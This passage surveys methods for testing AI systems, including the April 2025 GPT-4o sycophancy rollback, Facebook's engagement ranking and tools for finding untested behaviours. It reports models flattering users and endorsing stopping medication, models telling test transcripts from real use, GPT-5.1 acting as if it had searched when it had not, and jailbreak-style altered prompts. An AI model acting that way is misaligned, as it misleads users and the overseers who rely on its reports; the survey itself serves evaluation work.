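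Reducing the randomness helps only partly. Developers control it with a setting called temperature, and at zero the model should always choose the most probable next word. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) found a failure rate of about 5.5% at temperature 0 and 7.6% at temperature 1. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often small models switched between refusing and answering the same request. The rate was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Testing at a low temperature is also misleading if the product uses a higher one.

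Larger models can be unstable too. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) tested Agent S3, a system that uses GPT-5 to operate a computer. The agent tried each task ten times. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%. So for many tasks, a single pass would have been partly luck.

Relying on a pass also means assuming that the model behaves the same way outside the test. This is uncertain because leading models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance, as Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench*.

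### Comparing one version with the next

A passed test is much more useful for finding out whether an update has made a system worse. The team runs the same cases on the old and new versions and compares the results, so the cases don't need to represent everything that users might write.

Miller recommends comparing the two versions' results case by case. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so much of the variation from the choice of questions cancels out. In one of his examples, where two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this reduces the variance of the estimated difference by a third. Many weaknesses of a suite also matter less, because they affect both versions. But if a test is wrongly based on the assumption that faithfulness is mutual, an update that corrects the same mistake in the model will appear to make the model worse.

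*Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) presents a tool for comparing a new version of a system with the current one. The tool creates a fixed set of original and altered inputs, records how the current version handles them, and then runs the new version on the same set. To separate a loss of consistency from ordinary mistakes, it counts only cases where both versions classify the original input correctly.

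Behavioural tests on four successive versions of a BERT-type classifier found 16 regressions, meaning behaviours that had become worse. In one case, retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73% on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the share of cases in which extra spaces left the answer unchanged fell from 69% to 45%. A team that looked only at accuracy would have missed this regression. The fall may overstate what users lost, because the old version was so inaccurate that some of its consistency may have come from answers that depended little on the input.

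The number of regressions depends on a threshold the user sets. One group of sentiment tests received no warning although its pass rate dropped by 4.8 percentage points, and a slightly stricter threshold would have flagged it.

Updates often break individual cases while improving the average. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, measured this with the negative flip rate, the share of cases that the old version gets right and the new one gets wrong. They found such flips across a standard set of language tasks, then used CheckList to see which linguistic abilities had suffered. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found the same problem in language models that judge search results. With one prompt, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements. Moving back would have lost 21.8%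 of the newer model's, so the update was worthwhile overall.

Teams can't easily predict which cases an update will break. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for warning signs in the models' outputs and found none that worked everywhere. Teams can instead keep old cases and rerun them. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen suite of essential tasks and earlier failures, run automatically whenever the model, the prompt or the document collection behind the product changes. Anthropic says a system should pass nearly 100% of such a suite. At that pass rate, the suite is useless for ranking good systems, but a new failure is easy to notice.

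Providers sometimes change a model without announcing it. In a small manual check, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the provider had changed something behind the same model name. That is possible, but one rerun can't show whether the model had changed or just gave a different answer by chance.

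The same uncertainty affects tests for faults that a team has already repaired. If a fault returns but appears in only 10% of runs, the team would need 29 runs of that case to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a suite of 200 earlier failures, that comes to 5,800 runs after every update.

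## What happened when a known problem was missing from the tests?

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. Sycophancy was a known problem, and OpenAI's guidelines for its models instructed them to avoid it, but the company had no release test for it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) is the main record of what went wrong.

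### What the update changed

In the final stage of training, a model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals reflect qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

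Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so rewarding thumbs-up ratings probably made the problem worse. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, also reports that the training gave too much weight to exchanges that users had liked.

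OpenAI said the updated model complimented people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

### The checks before release

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | "Generally looked good" |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | Among the best of the candidate versions |
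| Live comparison with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model comes across in conversation | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| Sycophancy evaluation | – | OpenAI had none in its release process |

The good result in the live comparison was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings and then judged it by thumbs-up ratings too. If people reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the comparison. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people in the trial were also more likely to return to this version every day, but that might mean it was more useful or only that it was more flattering.

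Accounts differ on how clearly the expert testers saw the problem. OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users, and three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, people noticed something wrong before the launch, and OpenAI went ahead because the metrics were good, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

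### The rollback

OpenAI began the release on 24 April and completed it the next day. Users complained almost at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects more worrying reports, including one that the model endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

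The rollback removed the worst version, but the problem remained. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and the restored version, from late March, was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have undone improvements in maths, science and coding.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates early. It also promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the live comparison looked good.

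### Three ways to miss a behaviour

The main presupposition of a checklist is that its authors know which behaviours to guard against. OpenAI did know about sycophancy, and still released a sycophantic model. A bad behaviour can get through a release process because of:

- a gap in knowledge, when nobody has thought of the behaviour;
- a gap in the tests, when people know about the behaviour but no test checks for it;
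- a gap in authority, when someone notices the behaviour but the observation can't stop the release.

Sycophancy was largely a known problem before the GPT-4o case. A researcher had described the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and Anthropic had built an evaluation for it in 2022. Georgetown Law points to public test sets that OpenAI could have used. OpenAI's own researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. However, the company underestimated how much the problem mattered because it had not fully recognised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

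OpenAI's tests clearly lacked a check for sycophancy, but adding one might not have stopped the launch. The company already had evaluations for hallucination and deception, and it mostly used them to track progress, not to block launches. If it had used a sycophancy test the same way, managers could have seen a poor score beside an excellent live comparison and still launched.

OpenAI gave its testers' doubts less weight than the live results. If those doubts had been enough to delay the launch, OpenAI might have avoided the problem without a sycophancy test. But letting testers' doubts delay launches would also hold up some good updates, because experienced testers are sometimes uneasy about changes that turn out well. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had raised doubts about earlier updates, so outsiders can't judge how much weight this warning deserved at the time.

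OpenAI has since cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour. But that decision followed test results, so it doesn't show what the company would do if testers felt something was wrong but had no results to support them.

### How developers test for sycophancy now

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) includes a sycophancy evaluation. OpenAI scored each model's replies to a fixed set of messages, similar to real ones, that could draw out sycophancy. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. OpenAI had also used sycophancy scores as a reward signal in training GPT-5, so some improvement on this test was likely.

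A second, more persuasive measurement came from an early trial with real users. OpenAI took a random sample of responses and found that sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The fixed test showed a similar drop, of 64%. In October 2025, OpenAI added a test set for emotional reliance, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

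OpenAI kept GPT-4o available until 13 February 2026. Silberling (2026), in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*, notes that it was still the company's worst model for sycophancy when it was withdrawn. The pressure that had favoured the April update also continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

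The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. It then used a language model to assess whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly.

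Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In some of the relationship conversations, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. It was about twice as likely to be sycophantic when users pushed back, which they did most often when discussing relationships.

The 9% average would badly mislead a company building a relationship-advice service on Claude, because the sycophancy rate in relationship conversations was 25%. These made up 12% of the guidance conversations, so they contributed about 3 of the 9 percentage points ($0.12 \times 0.25 = 0.03$), or a third of the sycophantic conversations. The rate for everything else was about 7%.

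Anthropic used the patterns it had found to write training scenarios about relationships. It then gave its new models the beginnings of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, and graded how the new models continued them. The test was deliberately hard, because models tend to stay consistent with what they appear to have said already. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved in other areas. Anthropic cautions that it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because much else had changed between the versions.

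### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook, now called Meta, had a similar problem with the recommender behind its News Feed, the personalised stream of posts. According to Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018), the company began to favour posts from friends and family over those from publishers and brands on 11 January 2018. Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, said the aim was "connecting with people" instead of "consuming media in isolation" (*Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, 2018).

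The Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) used internal documents to describe the results. Facebook judged the change by a points system for "meaningful social interactions". A like earned one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. The company then multiplied the points according to how the people involved were connected. Before multiplying, a post that started an argument with 20 significant comments earned as many points as a post with 600 likes.

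By these measures, the change worked. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, as the company had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. However, many users surveyed by Facebook's data scientists that summer felt that their feeds had become worse. In the autumn, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed complained that its most divisive posts were spreading best. BuzzFeed had lost traffic and had a commercial interest in complaining, but Facebook's own researchers reached similar conclusions, writing that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

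In an April 2019 report, two of the researchers described how political parties had adapted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the change. A test on logged data could not have revealed this, because the posts in the log would have stayed the same whatever the ranking.

A Facebook employee warned that favouring "controversial" posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, according to Washington Post reporting excerpted in Machine Learning Times' *Five Points for Anger, One for a ‘Like’*. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxicity. Facebook eventually cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, according to Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*.

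Other fixes met more resistance. The ranking gave extra weight to posts that people were likely to comment on or share as the posts passed along a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that reducing this weight for civic and health posts helped limit false content, and Facebook did so in spring 2020. Staff proposed extending the change to other subjects. According to an internal memo from April 2020, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", meaning a significant loss of meaningful social interactions. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political content.

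At Facebook too, people knew about the problem but could not get it fixed. The tests missed it because the company's points system counted comments without regard to their tone. Staff also lacked the authority to fix it, because any fix had to preserve the score that had caused the problem. OpenAI made much the same mistake when it used approval both to train its model and to judge it.

Facebook disputed the Journal's interpretation. A spokesperson told Fox Business (*Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*) that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed, and that meaningful engagement with friends and family was better for people's well-being than the alternative. The point about history is fair, but the researchers had made the narrower claim that the ranking rewarded outrage.

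In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Facebook vice president Nick Clegg (2021) replied to the newspaper's whole series on the company's behalf. He called it "just plain false" that Facebook systematically ignored inconvenient research, and argued that some proposed fixes had drawbacks that outweighed their benefits. He is right about some fixes, and selected memos can't show everything the company considered. But the evidence that political parties had become more negative came partly from the parties themselves, who had little reason to invent it.

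### Catching a behaviour that isn't on the list

Developers can find a bad behaviour in several ways without first writing a test for it. Most of these methods work only after some users have encountered the behaviour.

Open-ended hands-on testing is the main exception. Software engineers call it exploratory testing, and Ghazi, Petersen and colleagues (2017), in *A Decision Support Method for Recommending Degrees of Exploration in Exploratory Testing*, describe degrees of it that range from giving testers only the product and letting them try whatever they like to having them follow written steps with prepared data. In discussions with the researchers, testers at two companies named 17 considerations for choosing a degree, including whether it uncovers unknown faults, whether others can reproduce those faults and whether people can tell afterwards what the tests covered. The researchers then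 tried the method with seven experienced testers at Ericsson, which mostly used scripted tests, and it recommended spending more time on exploration.

Exploration takes skilled people's time, and an impression such as "it felt off" is easy to overrule. Testers can strengthen their case by turning the impression into a small test. For example, they could give the old and new versions 50 plainly bad business ideas and count how often each version praises them. That would take an afternoon and give managers a number to compare with the live results.

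A staged release, which gives an update to a few users before everyone else, limits the harm but delays the update and can miss problems that affect few people or take weeks to develop. In late 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial with 1,000 randomly chosen users would have about a 50% chance of including none of them ($0.9993^{1000} \approx 0.50$). A small trial also would not have warned Facebook about the political parties, because they had little reason to change their posts until most of their audience had the new ranking.

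User reports cost the developer almost nothing and can be fast, as they were in April 2025, but they came after the update had reached everyone. They also depend on users recognising a fault. In March 2025, a number of people had emailed Altman and other OpenAI leaders to say that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, but they didn't mean this as a complaint. The New York Times later found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't establish how much ChatGPT contributed, but they suggest that the people at greatest risk may be among the least likely to report a problem.

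Developers can instead monitor conversations, though monitoring often relies on a list of problems to look for too. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not signs of distress, so they didn't see how common the disturbing conversations were. Monitoring also intrudes on privacy and can be expensive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company now checks for misaligned behaviour whenever outside users have the model use tools, "with significant compute cost".

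### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a newer method that looks, before release, for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has listed. The company takes users' recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying information and the old model's last reply, and has the unreleased model write a new one. An automated audit then searches the new replies, which users don't see, for misbehaviour.

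Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5. They knew of only one significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT during that period. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The audit, applied in retrospect, found this fault, so OpenAI could have learned of it before the release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fault, which was fairly common.

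The method also estimates how often known faults will occur. Its estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but some errors were much larger. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted 1.7 cases of the calculator fault per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to reduce.

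Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the results are still accurate enough to show outsiders roughly which faults are common.

Rare faults remain difficult to find. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it. Past conversations also can't show how people will use a feature that doesn't exist yet. A common behaviour such as sycophancy would appear thousands of times in a million replayed conversations, but the audit would report it only if its designers had counted flattery as a fault.

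## Can the gaps in a checklist be measured?

Nobody has a complete list of the behaviours that matter, so a team can't calculate what share of them its checklist tests. It can only measure coverage against a list it can write down, and the result depends on which list it picks. HateCheck covers 100% of the 29 behaviours on its final list but 49% of the 59 candidates it started with.

The units of coverage are arbitrary too. A tester can count negation as one behaviour or split it into six. A suite that tests only one of those six covers all of negation by the first count and 17% of it by the second.

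Luz de Araujo and Roth's method of removing tests from a suite shows how a system handles behaviours it hasn't trained on, but it doesn't show how many behaviours the suite lacks. Researchers have tried several other substitutes for a complete list of behaviours, and some of them find gaps.

### Checking tests against developers' claims

Developers of large language models publish system cards, which are reports that describe how a new model behaves. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* presents LEST, a method that uses the claims in these reports as its checklist. The researchers applied it to the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in three areas: mental health and self-harm, violent and other harmful content, and fairness.

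Software picked out the relevant sections by comparing their headings with a description of each area. It then split the text into single statements and discarded fragments such as citations, which left 178 candidates. Three researchers read every candidate, voted on whether it was a claim about the model, and kept 56. They didn't count future plans, advice to users or descriptions of how a test worked.

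The researchers then asked whether outsiders could check each of the 56 claims by sending prompts to the model. Outsiders could check 29 of them. Of the remaining 27 claims, 18 concerned internal behaviour or an evaluation that outsiders can't repeat, six concerned one component in isolation, such as a guardrail, and three couldn't be settled by the answer to any prompt.

Finally, the researchers compared the 29 testable claims with 97 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public set of requests that a model should refuse. A prompt on the same subject as a claim counted only if the model's reply would be evidence about that claim. Seventeen claims had at least one such prompt, so the prompts covered 59% of the testable claims but only 30% of all the claims.

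A company could easily list the instructions in its own guidelines and note which release test checks each one. Doing this for OpenAI's guidelines in early 2025 would have shown that no release test checked for sycophancy.

This measure is weak because the developer writes the list of claims. All 25 claims from GPT-5.5's system card concerned violent and other harmful content, so a suite with no fairness tests could have covered them all. A developer could also raise its coverage by publishing fewer claims. LEST probably missed some claims too, since it retrieved only 10 of the 15 relevant sections, and the researchers didn't fully measure how many.

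The researchers also tested some of the claims with 1,836 altered versions of the prompts. Both models had refused more than 95% of the originals. Three other language models voted on each reply and flagged 312 cases in which a model refused the original request but complied with an altered one. People checked these cases and confirmed only 19.

In 159 of the 312 apparent failures, the alteration had changed the harmful intent of the request, so the model's answer was not evidence of a fault. In a sample of 150 altered prompts, 89% kept the harmful intent, compared with only 28% of the apparent failures. A model is more likely to answer a request that has become harmless, so a search for changed answers tends to find prompts whose intent the alteration has changed.

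The 19 confirmed failures contradicted six of the nine claims that the researchers could test this way, though at least one contradiction is debatable. In that case, the claim was that Claude Opus 4.8 declined some questions it could have answered on a bias benchmark, but that this did not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs. The researchers counted a list of ethnic slurs that the model supplied on request as evidence against the claim. The model should perhaps have refused, but the claim was about a different kind of question.

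### Having a model write the list

*Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeAudit, which uses a language model to generate the checklist for agents that act through tools such as email, calendars and bank transfers.

The language model receives a description of the tools in one setting and lists sequences of tool calls that a real user might trigger. It then identifies how each sequence could go wrong. For example, a search for a recipient might return two people, and the agent might pick one without asking. A transfer might use an outdated account number, or the agent might not check that a payment went through. The model produces 25 groups of such patterns and turns each group into 20 concrete cases, for a total of 500 cases per setting. The cases vary in the user's job and how much freedom the user gives the agent.

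To find out how many of these an existing benchmark already covers, the researchers turn the benchmark into rules. For each of its cases, a language model writes a short instruction, containing "MUST" or "MUST NOT", that prevents the agent's mistake. The researchers reduce these to a small set that still prevents the benchmark's failures. They then add the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time, dropping each new case once the agent handles it safely. An automated judge decides what is safe. The uncovered rate is

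$$\text{UR} = \frac{\text{new cases still unsafe with all the rules in place}}{\text{all new cases}}$$

The table gives this rate, in per cent, for four settings from a benchmark called Agent-SafetyBench.

| Model | Email | Health | Travel | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.4 | 69.6 | 51.8 | 63.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 52.2 | 62.0 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.8 | 18.2 | 21.4 | 11.0 |
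| Qwen3-32B | 45.0 | 39.8 | 46.4 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.4 | 36.8 | 21.2 | 19.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.2 | 33.4 | 25.6 | 20.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6 | 17.6 | 26.8 | 22.8 |
| GPT-5 | 9.8 | 13.4 | 8.0 | 7.6 |

These rates range from 7.6% to 69.6% on the same benchmark, so they depend heavily on the model. Chen and colleagues attribute GPT-5's low rates partly to its skill at applying a rule to situations that the rule doesn't mention. Llama 3.1 8B is a small, old model, and its rates may be low because of limited ability, for example if it often fails to complete the harmful action.

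The rate depends just as much on who writes the cases. When the researchers asked a language model for unsafe cases without working through sequences of tools, GPT-4o-mini's rate in the health setting was 20.2% instead of 69.6%. Changing the judge also lowered its rate for email from 56.4% to 45.8%. An uncovered rate of 50% therefore means that half of SafeAudit's own cases got past rules based on that benchmark, not that the benchmark misses half of all unsafe behaviour.

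In most settings, more than half of the remaining unsafe cases differed from every case in the benchmark in their mechanism, the situation or the step that went wrong. In one of these new cases, a user wanted an agent to answer an invoice and take the payment link from the same email, but the agent took the link from a different, forwarded email. The benchmark's maintainers could add tests for such cases. Still, paying through the wrong link is a familiar kind of harm, and the rate can't include harms that the generator would not produce or the judge would not detect.

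SafeAudit's rate levels off as it generates more cases, which shows that the generator is running out of new ways to get past the rules. There may still be many it hasn't found. Chen and colleagues do not claim completeness, because they consider the space of possible unsafe interactions unbounded.

### Reading the list from documentation and code

Developers of ordinary software often write down what each piece of code should do. Paul and Holmes (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Kill Scores*, used this documentation to look for untested behaviours in ten popular Java libraries. Their tool, BFinder, examines one method (a named piece of code that does one job) at a time. A language model reads the method's documentation and code and lists the behaviours a developer would expect. It then reads the existing tests and marks the behaviours they check.

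One method, for example, returns an empty array, and its documentation implies that it will return the same array every time. The only test runs all of the method's code and confirms that the array is empty. It doesn't check that repeated calls return the same array, so a programmer could change that behaviour without any test failing.

BFinder listed 20,729 behaviours and marked 5,083 as untested. After checking samples by hand, Paul and Holmes estimated that 71.3% of the 5,083 were genuine gaps:

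$$\frac{5{,}083 \times 0.713}{20{,}729} \approx 17.5\%$$

The estimates for individual projects range from 6.6% to 29.3%, but these are rougher because the researchers applied the same 71.3% to all ten projects. The tests for one library, commons-csv, ran 99.6% of its lines but left about 9% of the expected behaviours unchecked. Typical gaps concerned error handling, side effects and empty inputs, none of which is inherently hard to test. Five of the gaps pointed to inconsistencies in the software, which its developers then fixed.

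Automatically generated tests also left gaps. On four of the projects, one program left 20.6% of the expected behaviours untested, and another, based on a language model, left 27.1%. Neither used the documentation to decide what to test.

The 17.5% is a share of the behaviours that BFinder detected. Paul and Holmes couldn't calculate how many it missed, because there is no agreed list and people would divide the behaviours differently. They also left out methods that no test ran, where the gaps are presumably largest.

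This approach would be harder to use on a trained classifier, which generally has no specification. A team could instead have a language model read the team's content guidelines and promises to customers. That might reveal expectations the documents only imply, like the one about the array, but it would miss any with no basis in the documents.

### Grouping failures after the tests have run

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) starts from test results instead of a checklist. The method records which models fail each task and groups tasks with similar records. It can therefore group an arithmetic problem with a programming exercise if the same models fail both.

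Saban took 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks and collected results from 18 models, although 12 of them had results for only three of the benchmarks. The method took the 1,253 tasks that at least one leading model had failed and sorted them into 25 groups, giving a small weight to each task's topic. About 87% of the groups mixed tasks from different benchmarks.

Such groups can help to test a new model with fewer tasks. Saban left out each model in turn, built the groups from the others, and used a small sample of tasks to rank the left-out model's weaknesses. With 50 tasks spread across the groups, the ranking agreed well with the one based on all the tasks (Kendall's τ of 0.81). With 50 tasks spread evenly across the benchmarks, τ was 0.64, and with 50 random tasks it was 0.34. By 100 tasks, spreading them across the groups was no better than spreading them across the benchmarks.

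Someone writing a checklist could use the same technique to find tests that nearly always pass or fail together and so may add little to one another. They might also find a kind of failure that the checklist has no heading for. Saban applied the technique to 363 conversation tasks and found a group of 162 that all five models failed, whichever skill the task was meant to test. Most were among the longest conversations. The technique grouped the tasks without information about their length, but Saban had already considered length and deliberately varied it when designing the tasks.

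The groups can also reflect faults in the tests. All the leading models used to select the tasks failed 453 of 500 exercises from MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, and 356 of 500 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. Leading models normally do well on both, so a fault in the scoring is more likely than a weakness shared by every model. These 809 tasks are nearly two-thirds of those the method grouped. Saban suspects that a similar fault explains a group of 21 conversations that only GPT-5.4 failed.

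FailureScope can create new headings only for failures that existing tests already expose. Its six benchmarks cover maths, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. If a model passed all six but still flattered its users, FailureScope would not produce a group of sycophantic answers.

### Estimating what two teams have missed

Biologists can estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, then catching a second batch and counting how many have marks. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) describes how software engineers have adapted this method, called capture-recapture, since the 1970s. Faults take the place of animals, and each inspector's findings count as one catch.

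If one team finds $n_1$ faults, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ of them are the same, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

Suppose one team finds 30 faults in a chatbot, another finds 24, and 12 are the same. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30 faults, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the faults, there are $24 / 0.4 = 60$ in total. Together the teams found $30 + 24 - 12 = 42$ different faults, so 18 remain.

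This calculation estimates how many faults nobody has found, which a comparison with a list does not. But it assumes that the teams work independently and that every fault is equally easy to find. Suppose a system has 20 obvious faults, each with a 90% chance of being found by a given team, and 80 subtle ones, each with a 10% chance. On average, each team finds $18 + 8 = 26$ faults, and 17 of these are found by both. The estimated total is $26 \times 26 / 17 \approx 40$. Together the teams have found 35 different faults, so they conclude that about five remain, when the true number is 65.

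The error follows a general pattern. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two teams' chances of finding a given fault, and a bar marks the average over all $N$ faults, then

$$\hat{N} \approx N \times \frac{\bar{p}_1\,\bar{p}_2}{\bar{p}_1\,\bar{p}_2 + \operatorname{cov}(p_1, p_2)}$$

The covariance is positive when faults that are hard for one team are also hard for the other, which makes the estimate too low. In the example, the fraction is $0.0676 / 0.17 \approx 0.40$.

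In the extreme case, neither team can recognise some of the faults, and the estimate leaves them out. Suppose the chatbot in the first example has another 40 faults that appear only in Hindi, and nobody on either team reads Hindi. The teams would still find 30 and 24 faults, with 12 in common, and would still estimate a total of 60 when the true total is 100. If the teams instead divide the work, with one concentrating on negation and the other on fairness, they will find few of the same faults and the estimate will be too high.

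In practice, the estimates tend to be too low. Briand and colleagues used data from software professionals at NASA who had inspected documents with 15 to 29 known faults. Most versions of the method underestimated the total, and with fewer than four inspectors the results were rather inaccurate. They recommend a version that allows for some faults being harder to find than others. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also report underestimation and propose a correction based on experience.

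Testers of a language model would also have to decide when two failures count as the same fault. Suppose one team reports that a sentiment classifier labels "I am a cancer survivor" negative, and another reports the same about "I am hard of hearing". Counting these as one fault raises $m$ and lowers the estimated total. Using two AI systems as the teams would make testing cheaper, but systems trained on similar text would probably miss many of the same faults.

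### Estimating what users will run into

A count treats every fault alike, although one fault on a sign-in screen affects more people than ten in an obscure menu. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, therefore use a different measure. If trial users send in $n$ reports, and $s$ faults appear in exactly one report each, they estimate the combined frequency of all the unseen faults as

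$$\hat{U} = \frac{s}{n}$$

Few common faults can remain unseen if nearly every report repeats a known fault, but if many faults have been reported only once, there are probably others that no one has reported yet. The chance that the next report will describe a new fault can be estimated by dividing the number of faults reported only once by the total number of reports. For example, if 200 reports include 12 such faults, the estimate is $12/200 = 6\%$.

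When the data are fault reports, this figure is the chance that the next report will concern a new fault. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas instead interpret it as the share of users who will meet an undiscovered fault. If only one user in 50 runs into any fault, 6% of reports corresponds to about 0.12% of users.

The estimate they call an upper bound is one only on average. In one of their simulations, with 20 equally common faults and 50 reports, it was at least as high as the true value in only 57% of runs. A team that wanted a safe limit would need to add a margin. It would also have to keep duplicate reports, because merging them makes each fault look as if only one person had reported it.

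This measure comes closest to including behaviours that nobody has named, since users can complain about something that is on no list. It estimates how often such faults will turn up but does not identify them. It also includes only what users recognise as a fault, so the people who wrote to OpenAI in March 2025 to say how well ChatGPT understood them would not have added to the count.

### Applying these methods to recommenders

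All these studies concern language models or ordinary software, not recommenders. Some of their methods would transfer to recommenders more easily than others.

A large platform's risk assessment under the Digital Services Act could serve as the list of claims. The gaps found would then depend on how the platform had defined its risks. For example, a suite could cover everything in TikTok's assessment of election risks and still have no test for manipulation of TikTok's recommender.

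Grouping the Last.fm users in EvalRS 2022 by which of the 50 teams' recommenders served them badly might have revealed a neglected group that the organisers' own divisions had missed. But a typical entry missed the hidden song more than 98% of the time, so if each miss counted as a failure, nearly every user would have had the same record. The organisers would have needed a finer measure of failure, such as how far each suggestion was from the music the user played.

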